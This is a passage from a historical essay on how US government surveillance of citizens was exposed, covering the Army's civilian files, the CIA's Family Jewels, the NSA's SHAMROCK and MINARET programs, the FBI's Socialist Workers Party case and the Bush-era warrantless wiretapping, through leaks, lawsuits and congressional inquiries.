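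Ervin wanted to test the story without committing himself to it, so Pyle and a reporter went to Chicago and questioned O'Brien over 36 hours. They believed him. On 16 December Ervin told the Senate that the Army had reportedly targeted 800 people in Illinois alone, among them Senator Adlai Stevenson III. The secretary of the Army flatly denied this after a three-day check in which his staff did little more than ask O'Brien's former superiors. Two months later, the Army admitted it had found a file on Stevenson.

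Ervin finally held his hearings in February and March 1971. The Pentagon's chief witness spent a morning reading out a 50-page statement, and most of the reporters had left by the time senators could question him. The defense secretary refused to send the generals who could explain the program. The Pentagon took until mid-1972 to clear the subcommittee's reports for publication. The officer it sent to read them finished in an hour and a quarter and found nothing that needed to stay secret.

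By then the subcommittee had better sources than the official witnesses. William Rehnquist, then a Justice Department official and later chief justice, had handed over a stack of Army printouts and papers more than four feet high. A serviceman in the Pentagon office that dealt with the inquiry was also secretly keeping Ervin's staff informed. Even with a sympathetic chairman and the power to call witnesses, the inquiry relied on insiders who went around their superiors.

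The Senate Subcommittee on Constitutional Rights' *ARMY SURVEILLANCE OF CIVILIANS* (1972) showed that almost every major Army unit in the country had kept its own files on civilian politics. One headquarters in Texas reported the equivalent of 100,000 file cards. Ervin wrote in the preface that neither Congress nor the Pentagon's civilian leaders had a routine way to review the program until former agents "blew the whistle in 1970". He judged the files worthless to the commanders who were supposed to use them.

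The Army tightened its rules in June 1970, destroyed most of the files and closed the program. Destroying the files protected the people named in them, but it also destroyed evidence of what agents had done. Ervin wanted a law against such surveillance in case the Army resumed it in a later crisis, but his bill never got out of committee. Pentagon investigators searched Pyle's articles for errors and, when that failed, accused him of fathering illegitimate children. President Nixon's staff put him on a list of enemies, and the tax authorities audited him and found that he and his wife had overpaid by $154.

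### The CIA's junior staff and the Hersh story

Pyle had to leave the Army before he could object effectively. In the late 1960s, some junior CIA employees came to suspect that a program to look for foreign influence on the anti-war movement had turned into spying on Americans. They complained internally, and for a while this seemed to work. Richard Helms, then the director, called several younger officers into a conference room and told them that the president had asked for the work and that the CIA had a legitimate part in it. He recalled the meeting in an interview that the CIA published alongside one with William Colby as *Reflections of DCI Colby and Helms on the CIA's "Time of Troubles"*.

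The doubters had another chance to object in May 1973, when James Schlesinger ordered the review that produced the Family Jewels file. His order went to all employees, and some responded by citing the anti-war program. Colby issued stricter instructions that August and ended the program in March 1974, nine months before the public heard of it. The junior staff may also have prompted him to inform Congress. Hersh (1974), in *HUGE C.I.A. OPERATION REPORTED IN U.S. AGAINST ANTIWAR FORCES*, reported that Colby decided to brief the committee chairmen because of "prodding from below".

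Colby's own memories of those briefings are unflattering to everyone involved. Lucien Nedzi, the House overseer who read the file, asked why the CIA did not publish it and "get the catharsis out of the way". Colby said publication would be a disaster and talked him out of it. Senator Stuart Symington did not seem very anxious to know. When Nedzi asked whether anything of the kind was still happening, Colby said absolutely not. But the anti-war program continued until the following March, though Colby may have meant only that its improper parts had stopped. He and Schlesinger also never told the White House about the file, and Colby could not really explain why.

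Seymour Hersh, a *New York Times* reporter who had exposed the massacre of Vietnamese villagers at My Lai, pieced the story together from several sources. Colby believed Hersh could not have done it without the 1973 review. That is plausible, because compartmentation had kept these activities apart for twenty years. The review put them into one file that a number of officials knew about, which made them easier to correct but also easier to leak.

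Colby agreed to see Hersh in December 1974, hoping to calm him down. He said the CIA had done a few small things over 25 years that were "a little bit over the line". Hersh took this as confirmation. On 22 December the *Times* reported that the CIA had run a "massive, illegal domestic intelligence operation", with files on at least 10,000 Americans, and that a review had found dozens of other illegal acts going back to the 1950s. Hersh also reported that Colby had already briefed Nedzi and Senator John Stennis. A senior Justice Department official had apparently heard nothing, and exclaimed "Oh, my God" when Hersh gave him some of the details.

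Colby disputed the word "massive" a few days later in *Letter From Director of Central Intelligence Colby to President Ford*, but conceded much of the substance of Hersh's story. He put the number of files at 9,944, about a third of them FBI reports on American Communists. Most of the rest were by-products of work on foreign links or had begun with FBI requests. He admitted that the CIA had opened mail for twenty years, broken into premises and tapped two reporters' telephones. He denied Hersh's claim that it had put a member of Congress under surveillance, though it held files on fourteen past and present members. Hersh was therefore right about the files and the illegal acts, but his claims about their scale and purpose were less well supported.

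He had also missed some of the worst material. On 31 December Colby gave the Justice Department a list of eighteen legally doubtful activities, which the National Security Archive's *The CIA's Family Jewels* (2007) reproduces. The list included experiments on people who did not know they were subjects and plots to assassinate foreign leaders. The article contained nothing about either, or about SHAMROCK, the NSA's program for copying telegrams. President Ford was first briefed on the Family Jewels on 3 January 1975, well over a year after the committee chairmen. The CIA released most of the file only in 2007, fifteen years after the National Security Archive, a research group, requested it under FOIA.

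Colby thought Congress would have acted even without Hersh's story, because Mike Mansfield and another senator were already proposing a select committee in the autumn of 1974. But the Senate had rejected Mansfield's earlier plan for a permanent committee, and the chairmen who knew about the file had given their colleagues no reason to reconsider. Without the story, an inquiry would probably have come later, and its investigators would have known less about what to ask for.

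### When journalists agreed to wait

About a year before his story on domestic spying, Hersh learned of the *Glomar*, a ship the CIA was using to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. Colby went to see him and begged him not to write about it or even mention it to anyone. Hersh dropped the story. Colby later felt he owed Hersh a favour, which was perhaps one reason he agreed to talk to him in December 1974.

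Journalists also kept quiet about assassination for a time. In a background conversation with people from the *Times*, Ford let slip that the CIA's secrets included assassinations. The newspaper considered itself bound by the rules of the conversation and printed nothing. Daniel Schorr of CBS News heard about the remark and asked Colby whether the CIA had killed anyone in the United States. Colby's reply, "Not in this country," gave Schorr his lead.

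The *Times* faced a harder decision thirty years later. In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept, without a warrant, calls and emails between people in the United States and people abroad when officials suspected a link to terrorism. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally required a warrant from the surveillance court. James Risen and Eric Lichtblau of the *Times* learned about the program from nearly a dozen current and former officials who doubted that it was legal or properly supervised. One source, the Justice Department lawyer Thomas Tamm, later told *Newsweek* that he had called Lichtblau from a pay phone in a subway station.

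The administration had briefed a few leaders of Congress and of the intelligence committees, but they could not discuss the program with colleagues or staff. In July 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter saying he could not evaluate the program without expert help, and he kept a sealed copy to prove he had objected. Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, the presiding judge of the surveillance court, also knew about the program. She tried to stop the government from using information from it to obtain ordinary warrants from her court, but she did not rule on the program itself. Unlike Nedzi in 1973, Rockefeller and Kollar-Kotelly raised concerns while the program was running, but neither could take those concerns to anyone able to resolve them.

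Risen and Lichtblau had a draft before the presidential election of November 2004. Administration officials told the newspaper's editors that the story would help terrorists avoid surveillance and that legal checks had satisfied everyone involved. Bill Keller, the executive editor, decided not to publish. During the next year the reporters learned that officials had disagreed seriously about the program's legality, and Risen prepared to describe it in a book due out in January 2006. Bush invited Keller and the newspaper's publisher to the Oval Office in early December for a final appeal against publication. The *Times* published on 16 December 2005, leaving out some technical details, and Bush confirmed the program the next day. The newspaper's delay accounted for about one year of the exposure lag, which was just over four years.

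Keller had a reasonable case for caution in 2004. The attacks of September 2001 were recent, and an editor cannot easily judge how much a terrorist might learn from a news story. But the officials' second argument, a claim about the law, was misleading, and most of the people who could have corrected it were under orders to keep silent. Colby's appeal over the *Glomar*, by contrast, concerned an operation against a foreign navy that few Americans would have called an abuse. An official's assurance that everyone agrees a program is legal should count for much less when the program's legality is itself the story.

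A month earlier, the *Washington Post* had revealed the CIA's secret prisons but withheld the names of the eastern European countries that hosted them. The *Times* could probably have published a similarly limited story in 2004, since the details it eventually left out were the ones officials considered most useful to terrorists. Because it did not, Americans voted for president that year without knowing about the program.

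After the leak, the government changed the law more than it changed the surveillance. The Justice Department investigated the leak, and FBI agents searched Tamm's house in 2007, but prosecutors never charged him. The administration moved the program under the surveillance court's authority in January 2007. Congress then passed laws in 2007 and 2008 that, in the view of The American Scholar, strengthened a program that had clearly broken the 1978 act. The 2007 law allowed warrantless surveillance of communications that began or ended outside the United States. Publication had forced Congress to decide publicly whether to allow such surveillance, and it permitted much of what Bush had secretly ordered.

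Snowden cited the delay as a reason for not taking his documents to the *Times* in 2013.

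## Lawsuits, criminal trials and records requests

When reporters ask about a secret program, officials may refuse to answer, lie or ask for a delay, but a judge can order them to answer. Litigants have used that power in criminal cases, civil suits and suits for records, which differ considerably in how much a litigant must already know.

A criminal defendant can obtain records of secret surveillance while knowing less about it beforehand than someone who sues or files a records request. In *Alderman v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court held that the government must give a defendant its records of any illegal surveillance, so that the defence can check whether the evidence came from it. Defence lawyers could then ask for all such records without knowing whether any existed. emptywheel's *Unconstitutional Surveillance & United States v. U.S. District Court* describes how the lawyer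 William Kunstler did this early in a Detroit bombing case.

The plaintiff in a civil suit can demand documents and written answers through discovery, but must first allege a particular harm. Someone suing under FOIA does not have to show an injury but must describe the records, as Carl Stern could after he had seen the word COINTELPRO. Judges have dismissed many suits over secret programs because the plaintiffs could not prove that the programs had affected them, or because the proof was a state secret.

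### The NSA's watch list

The NSA gave its analysts watch lists of names and phrases to look for in the international messages it intercepted. Most of the names belonged to foreigners. On 20 October 1967, General William Yarborough, the head of Army intelligence, asked the agency to look for foreign influence on American peace and "Black Power" groups. Other agencies then began systematically sending Americans' names to the NSA, which searched for them without warrants.

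The Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* (1976) put the number of American names on this civil disturbance list at about 1,200 between 1967 and 1973. The FBI supplied about 950 of them. A single name could bring in many people's messages, because analysts could select anything to, from or about that person. By the NSA's count, the list produced about 2,000 reports for other agencies, a tenth of them from messages between two Americans. The real number was probably higher, since the NSA had destroyed its material from before the autumn of 1969.

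The NSA normally gave each report a serial number and filed it. From the start, it handled reports on messages between two Americans differently. Staff marked them Top Secret and "For Background Use Only", left out any mention of the NSA, gave them no number and kept them out of the regular files. In July 1969 a charter for the program, now code-named MINARET, extended these rules to every message to, from or mentioning an American. The NSA also asked some of the agencies that received reports to destroy or return them within two weeks, a request it did not make even for its most sensitive foreign intelligence.

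NSA officials said that the rules protected the agency's sources and the privacy of the people named. The Church Committee thought they also hid the NSA's part in work outside its normal mission. That seems right, because an official study could not cite an unnumbered report, and anyone searching the regular files later would not find it. Lew Allen, who became NSA director in August 1973, told the committee that the controls had significantly reduced the reports' value. He also said that the watch lists had helped prevent a major terrorist act, but an FBI official recalled getting very little of use from the names his bureau submitted. The committee found no significant foreign control of the protesters, which Yarborough had asked about.

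Some senior officials outside the NSA knew that it was monitoring Americans. In January 1971 its director, Noel Gayler, sent a memorandum on the agency's "contribution to domestic intelligence" to Attorney General John Mitchell and the defense secretary, Melvin Laird. According to his notes, Gayler also showed it to Mitchell's successor. None of them stopped the monitoring, and none remembered the watch list when the committee questioned them.

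### Two bombing cases in Detroit

Kunstler filed his motion in the case of three members of the White Panthers, a radical group in Michigan, who were charged in connection with the 1968 dynamiting of a CIA office in Ann Arbor. The government admitted to wiretapping without a warrant but argued that national security justified it. Judge Damon Keith ordered prosecutors to hand over the transcripts.

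On 19 June 1972 the Supreme Court upheld his order. It ruled that the government needs a warrant to wiretap domestic organisations, even when it believes they threaten national security, but it did not decide the rule for foreign powers and their agents. Prosecutors then dropped the charges rather than disclose the wiretaps, according to a local news report, *Court Dismises White Panther Suit*.

The ruling made the NSA's watch list hard to defend, though it did not mention the agency. The NSA was intercepting domestic groups' messages without warrants and had little evidence that the groups were working with foreign powers. Even so, the NSA kept the list going for another year, until a second prosecution threatened to reveal it.

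The Church Committee did not name this second case, but it was probably the prosecution of fifteen members of the Weathermen, a militant left-wing group, for conspiring to carry out bombings. Keith was again the judge. *F.B.I. Claims Innocence In Weatherman Bugging*, an Ann Arbor newspaper article, reported that he had demanded information on any illegal investigation by a long list of agencies, including the NSA. That matches the committee's account, in which some defendants belonged to a group that the FBI and the Secret Service had put on the watch list in 1971.

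The Justice Department had to ask the intelligence agencies what they had done before it could answer the court. On 28 August 1973, NSA officials told Henry Petersen, who would run the COINTELPRO review the following year, that the agency had intercepted the defendants' messages and that they opposed any disclosure. Petersen told Attorney General Elliot Richardson that his division had had "no previous knowledge" of the program.

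Petersen also asked the FBI how its requests to the NSA fitted with the 1972 Supreme Court ruling. Clarence Kelley, the FBI's director, replied that the practice was not really electronic surveillance, because the NSA did not know whose messages it might pick up. But the FBI had given the NSA names to look for, and more than 600 of them were on the NSA's watch list at the time. On 1 October Richardson told the FBI and the Secret Service to stop making requests. He wrote to Allen that the ruling made the legality of the watch list questionable.

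Allen had already stopped sending the reports in August. He accepted Richardson's instruction but insisted that the NSA had collected the messages incidentally while intercepting foreign communications. The government dropped the prosecution rather than explain the watch list in court, and the public did not learn of the program until 1975.

The Church Committee attributed the NSA's decision to stop watching protesters largely to the 1972 ruling and the fear that prosecutions would expose the agency's methods. But the courts were not the only reason the monitoring ended. In January 1973, a CIA lawyer had warned that a related list of suspected drug traffickers might be illegal. The NSA closed that list in June, partly because it doubted that it should be helping the police. It destroyed the drug records in late August or early September, just as Petersen was making his inquiries, and an official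 said there had seemed no point in keeping them.

Petersen seems to have been the first to recognize the problem, since Mitchell had heard something similar in 1971 and apparently saw nothing wrong. Keith and the Supreme Court forced the change without knowing what they were stopping, much as the Media burglars had with COINTELPRO. The remedy was weak because it was secret and no law forbade the watch list. A later administration could have restarted the list without anyone outside the government knowing it had ever stopped.

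### The Socialist Workers Party's lawsuit

When the Socialist Workers Party, a Trotskyist group with about a thousand members, sued in July 1973, it knew little about what the FBI had done to it. Its complaint mentioned visits to members' landlords and employers, a wiretap that a repairman had found, and three recent burglaries, which turned out not to be the FBI's work. It did not mention the FBI's program to disrupt the party, because the party had never heard of it.

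Stern's documents named the disruption program that December, and within days the party's lawyers sent the FBI written questions about it. The FBI answered that the program's purpose had been "to alert the public" to the nature of the party. Judge Thomas Griesa of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York called these answers "grossly deceptive" in his 1986 ruling. The records that the FBI finally produced in March 1975 showed that the program was covert and had included 46 operations. In one, the FBI told Chicago welfare officials that Clifton DeBerry, the party's 1964 presidential candidate, owed child support. Police arrested him at the hall where he was about to speak.

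The FBI tried harder to hide its burglaries. Agents had broken into the party's New York offices many times between 1958 and 1966. The complaint included a general charge of burglary, which the government falsely denied on the FBI's advice. FBI officials then hoped to persuade the party to limit its document requests to the years after 1966.

The plan failed. Crewdson (1976) reported in the *New York Times* that the known burglaries of the party's offices had reached 92, or about one every three weeks from 1960 to 1966. The party had published FBI documents about them, and the Justice Department was investigating whether agents had committed crimes. The party had correctly claimed that the FBI was burgling it, although it was wrong about the burglaries it listed.

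The files on informants took longest to get. In May 1977, Griesa ordered the attorney general, Griffin Bell, to hand some of them over, but Bell refused. Griesa held him in contempt in *Socialist Wkrs. Party v. Attorney General of U. S* (1978). An appeals court reversed the contempt order, and the party had to accept a court-appointed official's report on 14 informants' files.

Even so, the party learned that 52 of its 466 members in 1960 were FBI informants. About 55 informants held offices or committee seats in the party or its youth wing between 1960 and 1976, and some used those positions to discourage recruiting or argue for lower dues. Griesa found no sign that any informant's information had led to an arrest for a federal crime in about thirty years.

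The lawsuit also made the FBI more careful. In July 1976 an informant burgled the party's Denver office and showed the stolen files to his FBI handler. Because the case was pending, the FBI neither kept nor copied the files. It still told reporters that it knew nothing about the break-in.

In August 1986 Griesa awarded the party $264,000 for the disruption, burglaries and use of informants, and the next year he barred the government from using the files it had compiled illegally. The Militant's *SWP victory over FBI gave tool to defend workers' rights* (2016), the party's own account, says the party's lawyers obtained hundreds of thousands of pages before trial. The suit uncovered a great deal, but it did much less to stop the conduct, since the disruption program and the New York burglaries had ended before the party filed it.

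### Asking for the records

The Committee in Solidarity with the People of El Salvador (CISPES) opposed American support for the Salvadoran government in the 1980s. The FBI began investigating it in 1981, first to learn whether it was acting as a foreign agent and later on the theory that it was helping terrorists. In January 1988 the Center for Constitutional Rights, a legal advocacy group, published more than a thousand pages of files that the FBI had released under FOIA. The investigation had spread to field offices across the country and drawn in churches, unions and student groups.

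FBI Director William Sessions at first defended the investigation but disciplined six employees over it later that year. According to The Militant, the Socialist Workers Party's leader, Jack Barnes, thought the scandal had helped persuade the government that March to drop its appeal against Griesa's ruling. The timing makes this plausible, though the government never confirmed it.

The release showed how large the investigation had been, but an insider had already disclosed its existence. Frank Varelli, an informant who had infiltrated CISPES in Dallas, described his work to a House subcommittee in February 1987. As the target, CISPES also knew which files to ask for.

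Records requests have also revealed more about MINARET. The National Security Archive (2013) asked for an internal NSA history in 2006, under a declassification procedure separate from FOIA. The NSA withheld much of it, and the archive appealed twice. Seven years after the request, an interagency panel released some of the names on the watch list. They included Muhammad Ali, the humorist Art Buchwald and Frank Church, whose committee documented the program. Tom Wicker, one of the journalists to whom the Media burglars had sent files, was also on the list. The history describes the operation as "disreputable if not outright illegal," which suggests that some people inside the agency had understood the problem.

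### A database in an export case

In 2011 federal agents were investigating an attempt to buy American electrical equipment for Iran. They looked up an Iranian suspect's telephone number in a database they did not identify, and found a call to Shantia Hassanshahi, a man in California. Officers later searched his laptop at Los Angeles airport, and prosecutors charged him with breaking the trade embargo.

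Hassanshahi's lawyers suspected that the database was the NSA's collection of telephone records, which Snowden had exposed. They asked the judge, Rudolph Contreras, to exclude the evidence. In December 2014 he refused, but told the government to explain what the database was.

In January 2015 an official of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) stated in a short court filing that the agency had kept its own bulk records of calls from the United States to certain foreign countries. It had obtained them from telephone companies with administrative subpoenas, which an agency can issue without asking a judge. *USA Today* reported that April that the collection had begun in 1992, about 23 years before the filing, and had at times covered more than 100 countries. The Justice Department's inspector general later criticised the DEA for never fully examining whether its subpoenas allowed this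 collection.

The criminal case against Hassanshahi first made the DEA's database public, but the DEA had already stopped using it in September 2013, when the reaction to Snowden's disclosures made such programs hard to defend. Those disclosures had also given Hassanshahi's lawyers a reason to ask about a different secret database, and they learned of the DEA's as a result.

### How much did the courts find for themselves?

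In most of these cases, litigation added to what someone had already disclosed. Stern sued for FBI documents because of a word in the burglars' files, and the party learned of the disruption program from the documents he obtained. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Klayman v. Obama*, Verizon customers sued the NSA on 6 June 2013, the day after the *Guardian* published the order to hand over call records.

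The lawsuit brought by Abdeen Jabara, a Detroit lawyer active in Arab-American causes, comes closer to being an exception. He sued the FBI in 1972 after reading in *Newsweek* that the government had put 26 Arabs in the United States under electronic surveillance. As he recalled in Democracy Now!'s *Arab-American Attorney Abdeen Jabara* (2013), the FBI admitted that another agency had given it information about him, and the court made it name the agency, which was the NSA. Jabara had never heard of it. Freeman (1979) found in *Jabara v. Kelley* that the FBI had shared information about him with 17 American agencies and three foreign governments, although nothing in the record linked him to a specific crime.

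Allen had described the NSA's watch list at a public Senate hearing in October 1975, and the judge in Jabara's case was still ruling on disclosure in 1977. Democracy Now! was therefore probably wrong to present the case as the first in which the NSA admitted to spying on an American, though it may have been the first about a named person. Jabara also had *Newsweek*'s report to start from. His suit still shows that a plaintiff can begin with a vague suspicion about one agency and end up with evidence about another.

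The clearest exception is the 1973 trial of Daniel Ellsberg and Anthony Russo for leaking the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. That April, prosecutors told the judge, Matthew Byrne, that two organisers of the Watergate burglary had also arranged a break-in at the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist. *All Charges Against Pentagon Papers Leaker Dropped; Judge Blasts Governmental Misconduct*, a page from a Watergate timeline, names John Dean, the White House counsel, as the likely source. Prosecutors had also insisted that nobody had wiretapped Ellsberg, but the FBI's acting director then found that agents had recorded him. Byrne dismissed the charges in May. Time's *Pentagon Papers* reported that he doubted any investigation could give satisfactory answers about conduct "shielded so long from public view".

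An insider probably supplied the information, but it became public because of the prosecutors' duty to the defendants. News of the break-in revealed that the CIA had given equipment to one of the break-in's organisers, which led Schlesinger to order the review that produced the Family Jewels.

The Ellsberg, MINARET and DEA disclosures came out of criminal cases, probably because a defendant can make the government search its own files for something nobody outside suspects. But prosecutors can avoid answering by dropping the charges, as they did in both Detroit cases. They faced the same choice after charging Robert Berrellez, an official of the telephone company ITT, with perjury and conspiracy. According to the newspaper report *ITT Jury Dismissed, Deadline Set*, the judge rejected a plan to keep classified material out of the trial and gave prosecutors a few days to decide whether to continue.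 They then dropped the case. In 1980 Congress passed the Classified Information Procedures Act, which lets judges rule on secret evidence before trial and accept summaries in place of documents. Prosecutors now have to abandon fewer cases, but defendants have less chance of forcing a secret into the open.

Prosecuting the officials responsible might have exposed more, but the Justice Department seldom did so. In 1977 its lawyers considered charging people at the CIA and the NSA over 23 kinds of questionable eavesdropping, but no charges followed. In their summary, which The Intercept published in 2014 as *Department of Justice Prosecutive Summary into NSA and CIA Criminal Activities*, they concluded that only eight of the 23 deserved further discussion. The lawyers thought presidents had described their own wiretapping powers so loosely that some officials naturally assumed national security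 made their actions legal.

A defendant's right to the records also depends on prosecutors admitting the surveillance. The 2008 law that created Section 702 required prosecutors to tell defendants when they used evidence from it, but they told none until October 2013, after Snowden's disclosures. Agron Hasbajrami, charged in 2011 with supporting terrorism, learned of the surveillance only after he had pleaded guilty. The Intercept (2025) reported that a judge had ruled in his favour on the FBI's searches of the intercepted messages, in a heavily redacted decision released more than thirteen years after his arrest.

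## What congressional inquiries found for themselves

Unlike a court, a congressional committee can open an inquiry on its own. It can also demand documents and question witnesses under oath. The abuse Congress has the best claim to have uncovered for itself is SHAMROCK, in which the NSA and its predecessors copied international telegrams from 1945 to 1975. Church Committee staff pieced together most of the story, but they needed a CIA file to begin and a leak to get much further.

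### Thirty years of telegrams

Military censors read international telegrams during the Second World War. On 18 August 1945, four days after Japan surrendered, two representatives of the Army's signals intelligence service went to New York to ask the telegraph companies to keep supplying foreign governments' messages. As the Church Committee recounts in *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, an ITT official flatly refused. Western Union agreed, provided the attorney general did not rule the work illegal. The Army representatives then returned to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company to refuse. ITT gave in on similar terms, and RCA soon joined. The companies' lawyers had advised against taking part, and executives feared that the telegraph workers' union would expose them. The committee found no document showing that the attorney general had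 approved the copying before it began.

The companies wanted firmer promises in 1947. Defense Secretary James Forrestal told ITT and RCA, in President Truman's name, that they would not face prosecution, but he warned that he could not bind his successors. In June 1948 his office tried to make the arrangement legal by amending the Communications Act, and explained where it stood with the companies to the chairmen of the Senate and House Judiciary Committees. The Senate committee approved the amendment in closed session but let its chairman decide whether to send it to the floor. The Defense Department did not want a floor debate, and the bill died.

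Two committee chairmen therefore knew something about SHAMROCK 27 years before the public did, including that its legality was in doubt. This comes close to Congress detecting the abuse first. But the amendment covered only foreign governments' messages, so the chairmen may not have realised that the Army was also receiving ordinary Americans' telegrams.

RCA and ITT handed over nearly all their international traffic, while Western Union supplied only selected foreign messages. People sorted the telegrams by hand until RCA and ITT switched to magnetic tape in the 1960s, which let NSA computers pick out any name on the agency's watch list. Couriers carried the tapes between New York and NSA headquarters in Maryland until 1966, when the CIA rented a Manhattan office where the NSA could copy them. The office was disguised as a television tape business. In the program's last years, analysts were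 reviewing about 150,000 telegrams a month. Many NSA employees knew that SHAMROCK existed, but only the director, his deputy and one manager were responsible for it.

### The search for a lead

L. Britt Snider was 30 when he joined the Church Committee's staff, after working on Senator Ervin's inquiry into Army surveillance. His supervisor told him and a colleague, Peter Fenn, to investigate the NSA, about which the press had exposed almost nothing. In *Recollections from the Church Committee's Investigation of NSA* (1999), Snider recalls that they learned little that spring. Congress's research service sent them one paragraph from a government manual and an inaccurate magazine article. The Senate Armed Services and Appropriations Committees each had only one staff member cleared for NSA information. Both staff members had budget figures but had heard of nothing troubling.

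The two men then tracked down some NSA retirees, who were willing to talk but complained mainly about parking spaces and colleagues who cheated on their hours. None knew of any surveillance of Americans. Because information at the NSA was compartmented, an investigator had to find exactly the right person, and Snider did not have an organisation chart. The NSA's director, Lew Allen, offered briefings, which taught the investigators a good deal about the agency's work but gave them no leads, partly, Snider admits, because they did not know what to ask.

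A draft of Allen's later testimony, kept with the White House's *NSA Open Hearings* (1975), lists the ways Congress was already scrutinizing the NSA. Allen had spent about seven hours that year before a House budget subcommittee and answered more than a hundred follow-up questions. House investigators had recently studied the agency for over a year, and Congress's auditors had kept staff on the premises since 1955. None of this scrutiny brought SHAMROCK to light. Much of it concerned money, and SHAMROCK probably cost very little, since the companies took no payment.

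The investigators got their lead in May 1975, when the Rockefeller Commission gave the Church Committee a copy of the Family Jewels. The file mentioned the NSA twice, once in a reference to the New York office where the NSA copied telegrams and once in a reference to a CIA request that the NSA monitor anti-war activists. Snider investigated the telegrams, and Fenn pursued the lead that led to MINARET. The commission may have known about the office for some time, because the committee cites an interview the commission held with senior CIA officials on 11 March, but the commission was investigating only the CIA.

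James Schlesinger, by then defense secretary, ended SHAMROCK in May 1975. He had known about it since the summer of 1973. The NSA told the committee that the program no longer produced much and that the risk of exposure had grown. In the NSA's *The Time of Investigations, Part 1 of 2*, the agency historian David Hatch instead credits Allen with closing it in the early 1970s because it failed the "smell test". Allen's handwritten note of 12 May 1975 contradicts this. It records Schlesinger's decision to end the program on 15 May.

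### How the inquiry got moving

In early June Snider asked the NSA about the New York office and heard nothing for weeks. In July he sent written questions signed by Church. The NSA replied that the subject was so sensitive that it could brief only Church and John Tower, the committee's senior Republican. Snider could not find a time when both were free.

The New York *Daily News* printed parts of the story on 22 and 23 July, and the *New York Times* followed on 8 August with a front-page report that the NSA was eavesdropping on most private cables. Snider writes that the *Times* story ended the stalemate, because the NSA now wanted to explain its side. He thinks the leak probably came from the committee's own staff, though nobody proved it. If so, a staff member got the committee its answers by breaking its rules after its official questions had failed.

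The NSA official who briefed Snider did not know when SHAMROCK had begun or who had approved it. He suggested asking Louis Tordella, the agency's deputy director from 1958 to 1974. One Sunday in September, Tordella talked to Snider at home until early evening. He angrily defended the companies, saying they had acted out of patriotism and never knew the NSA looked at Americans' messages.

Snider then questioned company executives under oath. ITT's lawyers objected to every question until he threatened to fetch a senator to overrule them. The executives said they had assumed the NSA wanted only foreign intelligence, but none could recall anyone at their companies asking whether that was true.

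Meanwhile, a press report had prompted a House subcommittee under Representative Bella Abzug to begin its own inquiry. According to the Committee on Government Operations' *Interception of International Telecommunications by the National Security Agency*, the subcommittee bypassed the NSA and went straight to the telegraph companies. The administration apparently did not notice until two days before Abzug's first hearing, which was on 23 October. Allen and several other officials then visited her to ask her to call it off, and Attorney General Edward Levi came to the hearing room to ask the same. None of them could tell her which national security interests were at risk, so she went ahead. Church's committee had postponed its own NSA hearings at Levi's request, but within hours of Abzug's hearing it voted to hold them in public.

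The White House papers suggest that this competition mattered. A memorandum to President Ford on 27 October warned that the two committees might compete for headlines, and that Abzug's inquiry could lead the senators to abandon their restraint. Ford agreed to let Allen describe the watch list in public but refused to let him discuss SHAMROCK, which none of Ford's advisers had wanted discussed.

Snider had recommended keeping the companies' names secret, since publicity might bring lawsuits and discourage others from helping the government. The committee's chief counsel, Frederick Schwarz, replied that the companies had owed their customers some privacy. Levi later made much the same case for secrecy to the senators in person. But the committee voted, largely along party lines, to publish over the president's objection, and on 6 November Church read out the report, including the names. Snider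 knew of no other case in which a committee had voted to publish information that a president insisted was classified.

### What the committees' powers achieved

Subpoenas worked better on companies than on the government. In February 1976 the parent committee of Abzug's subcommittee subpoenaed three FBI agents, a former agent, an NSA employee and executives of the telegraph companies. Ford claimed executive privilege, a president's power to withhold information from Congress, and Levi asked two of the companies to honour it. All five current and former government employees refused to testify. But Western Union International gave the subcommittee an eight-year-old list of NSA targets, and RCA turned over its records.

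Congress could not make the NSA search its files properly. The agency assured the Church Committee in 1975 that it had examined every document on SHAMROCK. The following March, when the final report was almost ready to print, the Defense Department told Snider that a junior NSA employee had been holding a file on the program. Nine more documents turned up in the National Archives in April. The committee learned of the 1945 bargaining and the 1948 approach to Congress only through these late finds. Snider thought the timing highly suspicious but had no time to investigate.

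With enough time and access, congressional staff made discoveries of their own. The Rockefeller Commission had concluded that the CIA gathered no information on Americans when it helped the NSA monitor drug traffickers' telephone calls. The Church Committee found a CIA memorandum from November 1972 showing that the NSA had given the CIA the names of Americans for this purpose. It also learned that until 1974 the NSA had kept files on about 75,000 Americans, and that for at least 13 years one or more CIA employees had worked in them full-time without NSA supervision. Part of this came from a CIA employee's testimony in July 1975, two weeks before the *Times* story.

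Church presented the inquiry as a model. In the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Activities*, the record of the October hearings, he described an intensive five-month investigation with access to NSA files and staff, and praised the agency's cooperation. Those five months began roughly when the Family Jewels arrived, so his account leaves out the earlier period when the inquiry's staff searched and found nothing.

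### A naval reservist's telephone call

The NSA also told the committee that it had closed its questionable operations long before. James Bamford, a law student and naval reservist, had reason to doubt this, as he later wrote in The Intercept. In October 1974 he had spent two weeks on duty at Sabana Seca, an NSA listening post in Puerto Rico. An operator there passed him earphones, and he heard Americans talking. The operator said he often heard Americans on certain channels he had orders to target.

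Bamford still held a security clearance and had sworn to keep the agency's secrets. He called the committee on 1 July 1975 and soon after testified behind closed doors in Church's private office. Staff members then made a surprise visit to Sabana Seca and, by his account, were shocked to find the program still running.

The committee's report does not name Bamford and dates the information to June, but the details match closely enough that he was probably the source. But the report supports a narrower claim than his. The NSA had closed its drug watch list in June 1973 but had kept monitoring some of the same telephone links between the United States and South America. It described this monitoring as foreign intelligence work. It stopped on 9 July 1975, about a week after Bamford says he called, and said the reason was that the monitoring had not been productive. In August it began requiring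 a senior official's approval before anyone monitored calls with one end in the United States.

A reporter could not have demanded to see the equipment at Sabana Seca, but the committee's staff would have had no reason to go there without Bamford. SHAMROCK followed a similar pattern. Snider learned from the CIA's file about an office he could ask about, and the leak made the NSA answer. His interviews and the committee's access to documents then produced a history going back thirty years, which no newspaper had come close to printing. Snider probably would not have found SHAMROCK without the file, since his earlier efforts had produced so little. Even so, the committee deserves credit for recognizing that an incidental mention of a rented office was worth months of work.

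### Iran-Contra and the officials who denied it

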